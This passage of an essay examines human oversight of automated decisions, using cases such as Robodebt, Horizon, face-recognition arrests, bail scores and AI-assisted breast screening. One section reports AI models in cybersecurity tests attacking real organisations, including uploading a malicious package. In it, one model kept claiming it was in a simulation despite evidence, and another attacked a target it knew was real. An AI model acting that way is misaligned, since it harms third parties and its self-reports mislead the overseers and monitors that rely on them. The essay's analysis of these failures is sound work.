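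The Dutch government resigned over the child benefits scandal in January 2021. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that each affected family was promised at least €30,000. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help with children in care, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a large database of photographs and returns the faces that look most like the suspect. American police forces usually say they treat a match only as a lead. Under the Orlando police policy, quoted by Right on Crime, a match is neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest.

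Police officers have sometimes trusted facial recognition matches too much. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, yet police held Woodruff for 11 hours. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that officers in other cases did not check alibis.

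Even officers who look for more evidence can be misled. In a Florida case described by Right on Crime, police put the matched man's photograph in a line-up and a hotel employee picked him out. The software had chosen him because he resembled the suspect, so the employee's identification was not independent confirmation. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to fool a witness. An innocent man suspected for some other reason would very probably not be one of them, but a database of 10 million people would contain about 100, and the software is designed to find them. Wessler (2024) warns in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that further investigative steps of this kind can worsen the unreliability of face recognition.

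The ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, knows of more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition software, the highest recent count. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine by March 2026. Of the ten cases public by August 2025, nine involved Black people, according to Biometric Update. There may be more cases, because police often do not have to disclose that they used the software. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts without knowing how many searches led to correct arrests.

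One man spent 17 months in jail. The harm can also last much longer than the detention. A woman in the ACLU of Georgia's account lost her job and was still recovering five years later. Detroit, where police made three of the known misidentifications, reached a settlement in 2024 that restricts arrests based on a facial recognition match followed by a line-up. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the city's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023.

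### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

AI companies give their models practice targets to test whether the models can break into computers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The company had believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet, and the models' instructions stated this, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. In the worst incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it.

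There was plenty of evidence that these systems were real, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger clues, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model could recognise a real system, but that being in the middle of the task biased how it interpreted the evidence.

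Anthropic's first explanation also relied too much on its models' accounts. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have relied "solely on what Claude said it believed", and reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. One of its new automated monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it took the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake.

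Anthropic has notified the affected parties, tightened its monitoring and given METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a simulation of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Most of what is known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, so METR's findings could change this account.

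### How the cases compare

| Case | Kind of system | Human check that failed | Who had to disprove the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | One division | Ombudsman, whom officials misled | Benefit recipients |
| Horizon | Conventional accounting software | Post Office investigators and courts | Subpostmasters |
| Dutch benefits | Self-learning risk model | Officials reviewing files, and courts | Parents |
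| Face recognition | Trained image matching | Detectives and witnesses | In practice, the person arrested |
| Anthropic's tests | Leading language models | Staff setting up and reviewing the tests | Nobody |

Robodebt, the crudest of these systems, harmed the most people. It ran for years on a whole country's benefit records while Anthropic's models were being tested, so the comparison doesn't show that simple software is more dangerous. Anyone could have found the flaw in Robodebt's averaging with simple arithmetic, and several people did, which shows that being able to understand a system is not enough to prevent harm.

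Most of the human checks failed because the checkers depended on the organisation or software they were supposed to check. The Ombudsman relied on what officials disclosed, and courts trying subpostmasters relied on the Post Office's account of its own system. Dutch officials saw flagged files but not the reasons for the flags. The hotel employee in Florida chose from a line-up that contained a face the software had found. Another reviewer would have achieved little in any of these cases without a separate source of information.

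Reversing the burden of proof moves the work of checking from the organisation to the person who knows least about the system. It also distorts the evidence about how well the system works. Suppose a department sends false debts to 100 people. Sixty never reply, ten pay to make the letters stop, and thirty find their old payslips and prove that they owe nothing. The department's records will show 70 debts that nobody successfully disputed and 30 mistakes, when all 100 were mistakes. A manager reading these records in good faith would think the system was right most of the time. Robodebt recipients found it particularly hard to respond because the scheme went back about five years, and the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

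Managers did not always look for faults in good faith, and several had reasons not to look at all. Robodebt's savings were already in the budget. The royal commission's preface, in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, criticises the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". At the Post Office, admitting to one bug would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction that relied on Horizon, so the admission became harder with each new prosecution. Dutch agencies were under pressure to catch fraud. A match gives a detective a named suspect in an unsolved case, and checking the alibi can only undo that. Anthropic blames haste for its July explanation, though any company would also rather blame a misconfigured test than its product. Unlike the Post Office's managers, it searched for further incidents and published the correction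 itself.

Robodebt was mostly a failure of policy and law, which the software carried out. Officials chose averaging and hid the legal advice against it, and clerks working by hand would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, whereas the automated scheme was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, which was possible only because nobody was looking at the files.

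The objection also fits the Dutch scandal well. The parliamentary inquiry behind the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) heard how public services had shifted from helping people to preventing fraud. Stricter laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes, while cuts and digitisation left people with less help filling in forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). An earlier committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, as Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents into a system that could ruin them over a small error, but the model that was used helped determine which parents those were, partly by their nationality.

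Horizon fits less well, because bugs in the software created the false shortfalls behind the prosecutions. But without the Post Office's conduct and the legal presumption that computers work correctly, a bug might have led to brief trouble for a subpostmaster rather than a prison sentence.

In the American arrests, officers often failed to follow a sound written policy, so a better policy alone would not have prevented the arrests. The objection is weakest for Anthropic's tests. People left the connection open, but nobody told the models to attack real companies, and one of the models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway.

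## When a person should overrule the system

Paul Meehl's review found that formulas nearly always did at least as well as experts, but he used an example to explain when a person should still overrule one. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, and predictions like this are right nine times in ten. If we know that he broke his leg this morning, we should overrule the formula.

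The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and it almost settles whether the man will go. Few facts are like that. If he had a cold instead, the chance of his going might fall from 90 to 70 percent, and the best prediction would still be that he goes. So a relevant fact missing from the formula is not always a good enough reason to reject its answer.

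In practice, people overrule formulas too often. CogSci Summaries quotes a 1989 paper by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that experts who are free to depart from a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and would be more accurate overall if they followed it. One likely reason is that almost every case has something unusual about it. A judge who looks hard enough at a defendant will find an odd detail and can probably think of a reason it might matter. Sometimes the formula already includes the detail, as when a judge detains someone for a long criminal record that had already raised their score. Judges also rarely discover that a detention was unnecessary.

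### How often an override has to be right

Consider a decision with two options, such as paying or refusing a claim, where both kinds of error are equally bad. An override corrects an error if the system was wrong and creates one if the system was right. If *r* is the share of cases that a person overrides, and *p* is the share of those overrides in which the system was wrong, then:

new accuracy = old accuracy + *rp* − *r*(1 − *p*) = old accuracy + *r*(2*p* − 1)

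A caseworker who overrides a system improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. For example, a system might be right in 85 of 100 cases, and she might override it in 10. If the system was wrong in 4 of those 10, she corrects 4 errors and creates 6, so accuracy falls to 83 percent. If it was wrong in 7, accuracy rises to 89 percent.

Being right half the time is hard. If she picked her 10 cases at random, the system would have been wrong in only 15 percent of them on average, and accuracy would fall to 78 percent. To keep accuracy from falling, she has to be more than three times as good as chance at finding the system's mistakes. This gets harder as the system improves. If the system is right in 98 of 100 cases, it makes only two errors, so someone who overrides it 10 times will create at least eight new ones. Anyone who overrides more than twice as often as the system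 errs lowers accuracy, even if they catch every error.

The break-even point moves when one kind of error is worse than the other:

break-even *p* = cost of the error a bad override causes / (that cost + cost of the error a good override prevents)

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as calling a healthy woman back for tests, a doctor should overrule a system's all-clear whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 10 percent, but overrule a recommendation to call a woman back only when that chance is above 90 percent. The same doctor can therefore overrule one kind of result too rarely and the other too often, and an overall figure for the accuracy of overrides would not show this.

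### Judges who overrode a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how good real overrides were in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

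A judge might override a recommendation just because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, which doesn't show whether she is better at telling which defendants are risky. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have missed court or committed another offence that led to an arrest. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers extrapolated from judges who released most defendants with such scores. Like the New York study, this method relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random.

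On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by flipping a coin.

These better judges were no more experienced than the others. They overrode about as often, and for defendants with similar records, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. How they used the facts outside the score seems to have mattered most. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the report, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which somebody else on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent crime. In a survey, they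 attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and self-reports are a weak guide to behaviour. Still, the pattern fits Meehl's broken-leg example well, since the better judges apparently could tell which facts outside the score justified overruling it.

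Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Any unusual fact that justified overruling the system therefore had to come from the report. Judges who question defendants might find more of these facts, or might just find more details that only seem to justify overruling it.

It would be difficult to let only the best judges override the algorithm and make the others follow it, because the researchers could estimate the share of good judges much better than they could identify which judges were good. Even with about 600 cases per judge, most individual results were too imprecise to tell.

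In the Wisconsin trial, a bail score did worse than the judge. That result is compatible with these findings because the trial also tested the formula's cutoff, whereas Angelova and colleagues took each judge's release rate as given. A court whose formula detains too many people should first move the cutoff, then check whether overrides still help.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from other fields. In one study, hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline doesn't apply.

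### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.39.

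The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
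| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for disagreeing with it. If they overrode the AI on a fifth of the reviews, for example, a fall in accuracy from 73 to 69 percent would mean that the AI had been wrong on only 40 percent of the reviews they overrode.

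These experiments are dated, because the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Better AI should help people more, but it will also more often be the stronger of the two, and that is when people's involvement lowered accuracy. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a hard test, though, because a hospital can choose the better one only if it already knows which that is.

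*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same experiments and found that most had given people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), but both figures were compatible with no difference.

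The contrast was sharper in experiments where the AI explained its answers. The combination did better by 0.30 when people also got feedback, though this too could have been chance, and worse by 0.31 when they got explanations alone. Plausibly, people need to see whether an explanation led to a right answer before they can learn which explanations to believe. But no experiment in the collection assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

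Even if feedback works, it is hard to provide for many high-stakes decisions. A radiologist can learn within weeks what a biopsy found, but a caseworker who refuses a valid claim may hear nothing more about it.

### Dividing the work

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave advice on the whole decision and a person then made it. Only three of the 106 assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22, but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance.

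A system can decide the cases where it has high confidence and pass the rest to a person. For example, out of 1,000 benefit claims, it might have high confidence on 800 and get 98 percent of those right, but get only 65 percent of the other 200 right. It would decide 914 claims correctly on its own. If a caseworker who is right on 80 percent of the difficult claims takes those 200, the total rises to 944. If she is right on only 60 percent of them, it falls to 904. Her accuracy on ordinary claims doesn't affect the result, so testing her on a typical sample could be misleading.

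Under this arrangement, she knows that every case she sees is doubtful, which should reduce automation bias. The arrangement depends on calibration, because nobody looks at the 16 errors among the confident cases. It also doesn't catch broken-leg cases. The formula gives the man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema because it has no information about his leg, so it would never pass his case on. Somebody who knows the missing fact, often the person the decision is about, needs another way to get a human to review the case.

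A second approach is to have the person and the system judge each case separately and combine their answers with a formula. Berger and colleagues write that the benefits are well documented. It works for the same reason as averaging several judges' sentences. Suppose a pathologist's estimates of the share of tumour cells are typically off by 20 points and the system's by 10, and neither is too high or too low on average. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average is typically off by about 11 points, slightly worse than the system alone. But if the formula weights the pathologist at 20 percent and the system at 80 percent, the error falls to about 9 points. Even a person who is much less accurate than the system can improve the result, provided that they make different mistakes and the formula gives them the right weight.

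Fixed weights also give too little influence to a rare fact that should decide the case. If the formula gives a 90 percent chance that the man will go to the cinema and we say there is no chance, the same weights give 72 percent. The person still needs some way to mark the case as an exception, which again raises the question of how often such exceptions are real.

### AI as a second reader in breast screening

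Breast screening has the best evidence on dividing work between people and AI. In Britain, two trained readers examine each mammogram separately, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration to decide whether to recall the woman for tests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, distinguishes three uses of AI: to act as an independent second reader, to sort mammograms by risk, and to mark images for both human readers.

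*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these on past mammograms from two London screening centres. Google developed the AI and employed some of the researchers. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs did the arbitration. Screening found 49.2 percent of cancers with AI as the second reader, compared with 48.0 percent with two human readers, and false alarms did not increase. Both detection figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer that came to light over 39 months, including many that the original readers had missed. The AI nearly halved the number of initial readings by people but led to 53 percent more arbitrations. Overall, the researchers estimate that it would reduce reading time by 40 percent.

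People overruled the AI at arbitration. Before that, the AI and the first human reader had together flagged 65.4 percent of the cancers. The published percentages imply that arbitration then dismissed roughly 3,900 false alarms and about 117 real cancers, or 33 false alarms for each cancer. By the break-even rule, these overrides were worthwhile unless missing one of the cancers was more than about 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, which some patients might well think it was.

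The arbitrating readers dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, 80 of which doctors originally found only later, between screenings or at the next one. It would be unfair to count all 93 as mistakes. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who saw nothing wrong there had a sensible reason to disagree, even though the woman did have cancer. More accurate marks might have helped readers catch some of these cancers, whereas telling readers to trust the AI more would also have brought back false alarms.

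Because the mammograms were old, none of these decisions affected a patient. The Swedish MASAI trial involved real screening decisions for 105,915 women. Its AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the others. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this method found 29 percent more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, with 44 percent less reading work.

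Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between a woman's all-clear and her next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to establish that AI support was not substantially worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

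This is a much better result for human-AI teams than the one Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the comparison is different. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, and the older experiments had also favoured the team on that comparison. The trial can't show whether AI alone would have done better still. As Sánchez points out, it also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

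Other researchers have added AI without replacing any of the existing readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than the two radiologists alone. Hiding the AI's result keeps it from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but this approach saves no reading time because both still read every mammogram.

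England began a much larger trial, EDITH, on 23 November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read every image (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The trial can therefore help decide whether one of the two human readers is unnecessary, but not whether both are.

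### When there should be no override

Moor thought it could sometimes be right to make overrides impossible, at least in practice. In his example, computers drive cars with far fewer deaths and injuries than people do, and the accident rate rises sharply whenever people override them. There would then be a strong moral argument for removing the override.

The argument for abolishing overrides is sound if its factual assumptions are correct. A driver who grabs the wheel has perhaps a second to think, and a mistake may hurt other people. But the evidence that overrides usually do harm comes from normal conditions. If a sensor fails, or the car is on a kind of road that is new to the system, nearly every override might be right, and passengers would have no way to intervene if overrides had been abolished. A deployer can also make overrides rarer without abolishing them, such as by requiring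 a written reason or a second person's agreement. That suits a bail court better than a car, because a judge has time to do it. According to Angelova and colleagues' figures, abolishing overrides would have reduced misconduct in the city they studied, but the court would have lost the corrections that its best judges made.

The standard counterexample to removing overrides is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

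Passing on a false alarm might have helped start a nuclear war, a far worse result than dismissing a real one, so Petrov could have been right to reject the warning even if he had thought it was probably true. Real attacks are also so rare that, as with fraud flags, most alarms will be false unless the system almost never makes a mistake. Moor himself had warned four years earlier that exaggerated claims about computers' abilities were especially dangerous when computers helped decide whether to launch missiles.

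Petrov's case refutes the claim that people should *never* be able to override a computer, but Moor didn't make that claim, and the case doesn't refute his argument about cars. A single case also can't show how often people who disbelieve an alarm are right. Petrov is famous because he was right, but the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification and shot down an airliner. The outcome if Petrov had reported an attack is also uncertain, since he couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

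His reasons are more instructive than the outcome. He knew something about how wars start that the satellite system did not take into account, and he had a second source of information that contradicted it. An officer who had neither, but couldn't believe that the Americans would attack, would have given the same answer that night and still been a poor person to rely on the next time.

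## What deployers must test, staff and put right

Petrov had a second source of information and enough standing to tell his superiors that the satellites were wrong. A caseworker needs her employer to provide both. How well people can correct a system therefore depends on what the deployer does before and after putting it into use, and sometimes the best choice is not to use it.

### Choosing not to deploy

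In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan criticise systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures in order to guide decisions about them. They studied eight such systems in detail, including the COMPAS risk score, and found that the same seven objections applied to all of them.

Several objections concern the prediction. The system predicts a proxy for what the deployer cares about, it was trained on cases unlike those it now handles, and nobody can predict much of what happens in people's lives. It may also be less accurate for some groups in ways that technical adjustments can't fix, and people may change their behaviour to improve their scores. Another objection is that proper appeals are expensive and can use up the savings that were meant to justify the system.

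A good prediction needn't lead to a good decision, and this is the hardest objection to solve through engineering. A court may know who is likely to miss a hearing without knowing whether jail is the best response. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, found that text-message reminders in New York City cut missed hearings by 21 percent. The people in that study had summonses for minor offences, so reminders might do less for defendants a judge is considering detaining. But a court can send reminders to everybody without using a risk score.

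Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful. Their argument applies only to predictions about the future, so it doesn't cover software that looks for a tumour already visible on a mammogram, or Robodebt's averaging, which wrongly estimated people's past income.

Human judgement may be worse than the algorithm. A court that rejects a risk score still has to decide about bail, and its judges will also be making predictions, using their own proxies and with more noise. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Where the law makes a decision depend on a prediction, the unpredictability of people's lives is a problem for judges as well as software.

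The reply is weaker when a decision needs no prediction. A health system looking for very sick patients can count each patient's current illnesses, and a school can offer tutoring to everyone who failed last term's maths exam. Published rules like these are also easier to contest than a score. Deployers should therefore compare a predictive system with every practical alternative, not only with an unaided official. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions to help organisations discuss whether a predictive task is legitimate and record their reasoning. A written record won't stop a determined minister, but officials would have found it harder to leave income averaging out of the Robodebt proposal if they had been required to record how the software calculated a debt.

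### Testing the system on local cases

A vendor's accuracy figures come from other organisations' cases, and results can vary greatly even between hospitals, as they did with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A deployer can test the system on its own cases by running it for a few months while staff make decisions as before, without seeing its output. Someone then compares both sets of answers with carefully researched correct ones. This also measures how often the staff are wrong, which the deployer needs to know to judge whether the system would be an improvement.

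A perfect test result doesn't prove that a system never makes mistakes. If its true error rate is *p* and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *rule of three* comes from finding the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in *n* test cases, a deployer can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 cases without an error, that limit is about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were 0.1 percent or more, 3,000 cases in a row would be free of errors no more than about one time in 20. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*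 when *p*, the error rate, is small.

If the test does find errors, the deployer needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

At ten minutes a case, researching the correct answers for 3,000 cases would take one person 500 hours, or about 14 weeks. A national benefits agency could easily spare that time, but it is perhaps too much for a small charity, which might reasonably settle for a weaker claim and a less risky use.

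The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the ones the system will meet. It also applies separately to each group and each kind of error. If only 150 of the 3,000 claimants are non-UK nationals, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 2 percent. If 3.5 percent of a hospital's visits involve sepsis, a test on 3,000 visits would include about 105 cases, and a model that caught them all could still miss almost 3 percent of later cases.

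A deployer that corrects the errors and then reruns the same cases learns very little, because the system may now be right only about those cases. Replacing the model also means starting the count again. If a developer hosts and updates the language model, the deployer should find out whether it can keep using the version it tested.

### Testing the reviewers

Airports test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording who reports them. A welfare office could run a similar test by taking claims whose right answers it had already established, attaching wrong recommendations to some of them and putting the claims in the ordinary queue. It would need a safeguard to stop any decision on these test claims from reaching a real claimant.

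Some planted cases should carry correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people tell right advice from wrong, and 20 of them used novices. Published figures are therefore a poor guide to how a deployer's experienced staff will do.

How often errors appear also matters. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. A training day on which half of the recommendations are wrong would probably make reviewers look much better at catching errors than they are in daily work, where errors are rarer.

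An office that handles 600 files a day and plants one error in every 100 files would have 50 planted errors in less than two weeks. If the reviewers caught 40 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. That is precise enough to show whether the office's checking works, but not to rank individual reviewers, because each would have seen only a share of the 50.

The office should also plant several kinds of error, since people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught some kinds far more often than others. Managers can only plant errors they have thought of, so good results don't guarantee that reviewers would notice a new kind. Reviewers should know that the tests happen and are meant to find out what the arrangement can catch. If managers punished reviewers for missing planted errors, some reviewers would start rejecting good recommendations to protect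 themselves.

### Giving reviewers enough time

If the office has two reviewers, each with seven hours a day for files, they have 14 hours for 600 files, or 84 seconds per file, before any breaks or phone calls. That is too little time for even the most conscientious reviewer to properly check a file that needs ten minutes.

In practice, reviews can be very brief. ProPublica reported in 2023, citing internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process dealt with routine matters after treatment. Even a routine claim takes longer than 1.2 seconds to read.

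To check all 600 files for ten minutes each, the office would need 15 reviewers. If it can afford only two, they can check 84 files a day, and managers have to choose which. If the system recommends refusing 60 claims, the reviewers could read all 60, plus 24 approvals picked at random. The office would then have to admit that software alone decides the other 516. This is more honest than having two people sign 600 decisions, and it concentrates their time on claimants who stand to lose money. The random approvals are meant to catch errors of omission, such as fraud the system missed.

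In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) sensibly proposes that reviewers need the authority to reach a different outcome, the reasons why the system flagged the person, and the time, training and standing to disagree. Hennis also suggests that reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can, but how often they do so is a less reliable sign of whether they can. If the system is very accurate, good reviewers will rarely have a reason to override it, and an override target would lead to bad overrides. Deployers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the system's output and checking whether reviewers correct them.

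### Monitoring and appeals

Even a well-tested system can get worse as its cases change. The 24 approvals checked at random each day come to about 500 a month. If 2 percent are normally wrong, reviewers will find about ten errors a month. Finding 20 by chance would be very unlikely, so the office should investigate at once. A rise from 2 to 2.5 percent could go unnoticed for much longer, so a deployer that needs to detect small changes has to check more files.

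It helps to decide in advance which result would lead the office to suspend the system, and to give the power to suspend it to someone whose budget doesn't depend on it. The managers of Robodebt and Horizon had strong reasons to interpret poor results favourably.

Random checks may miss a fact that appears in no file, so people also need a way to appeal. Michigan's unemployment agency had an appeal process that was nearly useless. For 22 months its software, MiDAS, decided without human involvement who had committed fraud. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) describes how MiDAS spread people's quarterly income evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. When this produced a discrepancy, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to a web account that a former claimant might not have opened for years. The questionnaire did not explain which income was in dispute, and failing to answer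 within ten days could lead to a finding of intentional fraud. People then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after that, when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

For an appeal to work, the deployer has to make sure that the notice arrives, that it names the disputed fact and that nobody loses money while the appeal is open, unless waiting would put others at risk. The person who hears the appeal must be able to look beyond the data the system used. This is expensive, as Wang and colleagues warn, and a deployer should include the expense when it estimates the system's savings. As with Robodebt, a low number of complaints is not good evidence that a system is accurate.

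### Repairing past decisions

Turning a system off doesn't undo its past decisions. Zinner calls the time between shutting a system off and undoing its decisions the reversal gap. In August 2015 Michigan brought back human review for new fraud findings, but earlier debts and wage deductions stayed in place. The state's auditor later reviewed about 22,000 of the agency's fraud cases and found that about 93 percent did not involve fraud. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants in 2022, seven years after the change.

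England corrected a similar or larger number of decisions in four days. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, a statistical model set students' A-level grades and put nearly 40 percent of them below their schools' assessments. The government then dropped the calculated grades and gave each student the school's assessment, or the calculated grade if it was higher. It could act quickly because the schools' assessments were already on file. Those assessments were too generous, more so in some subjects than in others, but universities needed grades within days.

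A deployer should keep a fallback. It should also record the data the system received, the version in use, its output and what the reviewer did, so that it can find everybody affected by a particular fault. It should then contact those people itself rather than wait for them to appeal. Under Robodebt, each successful appeal to a tribunal helped only the person who had made it. Keeping detailed records for years creates a privacy risk, which deployers can reduce by restricting who may read them.

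### What European law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

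The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply to those based "solely" on automated processing. For human involvement to count, guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities requires oversight by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's employees had been sufficiently involved when the company deactivated drivers for alleged fraud. Two years later the city's Court of Appeal disagreed in most of those drivers' cases, because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part was more than symbolic. A deployer that wants to rely on human involvement should therefore record what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed with the system.

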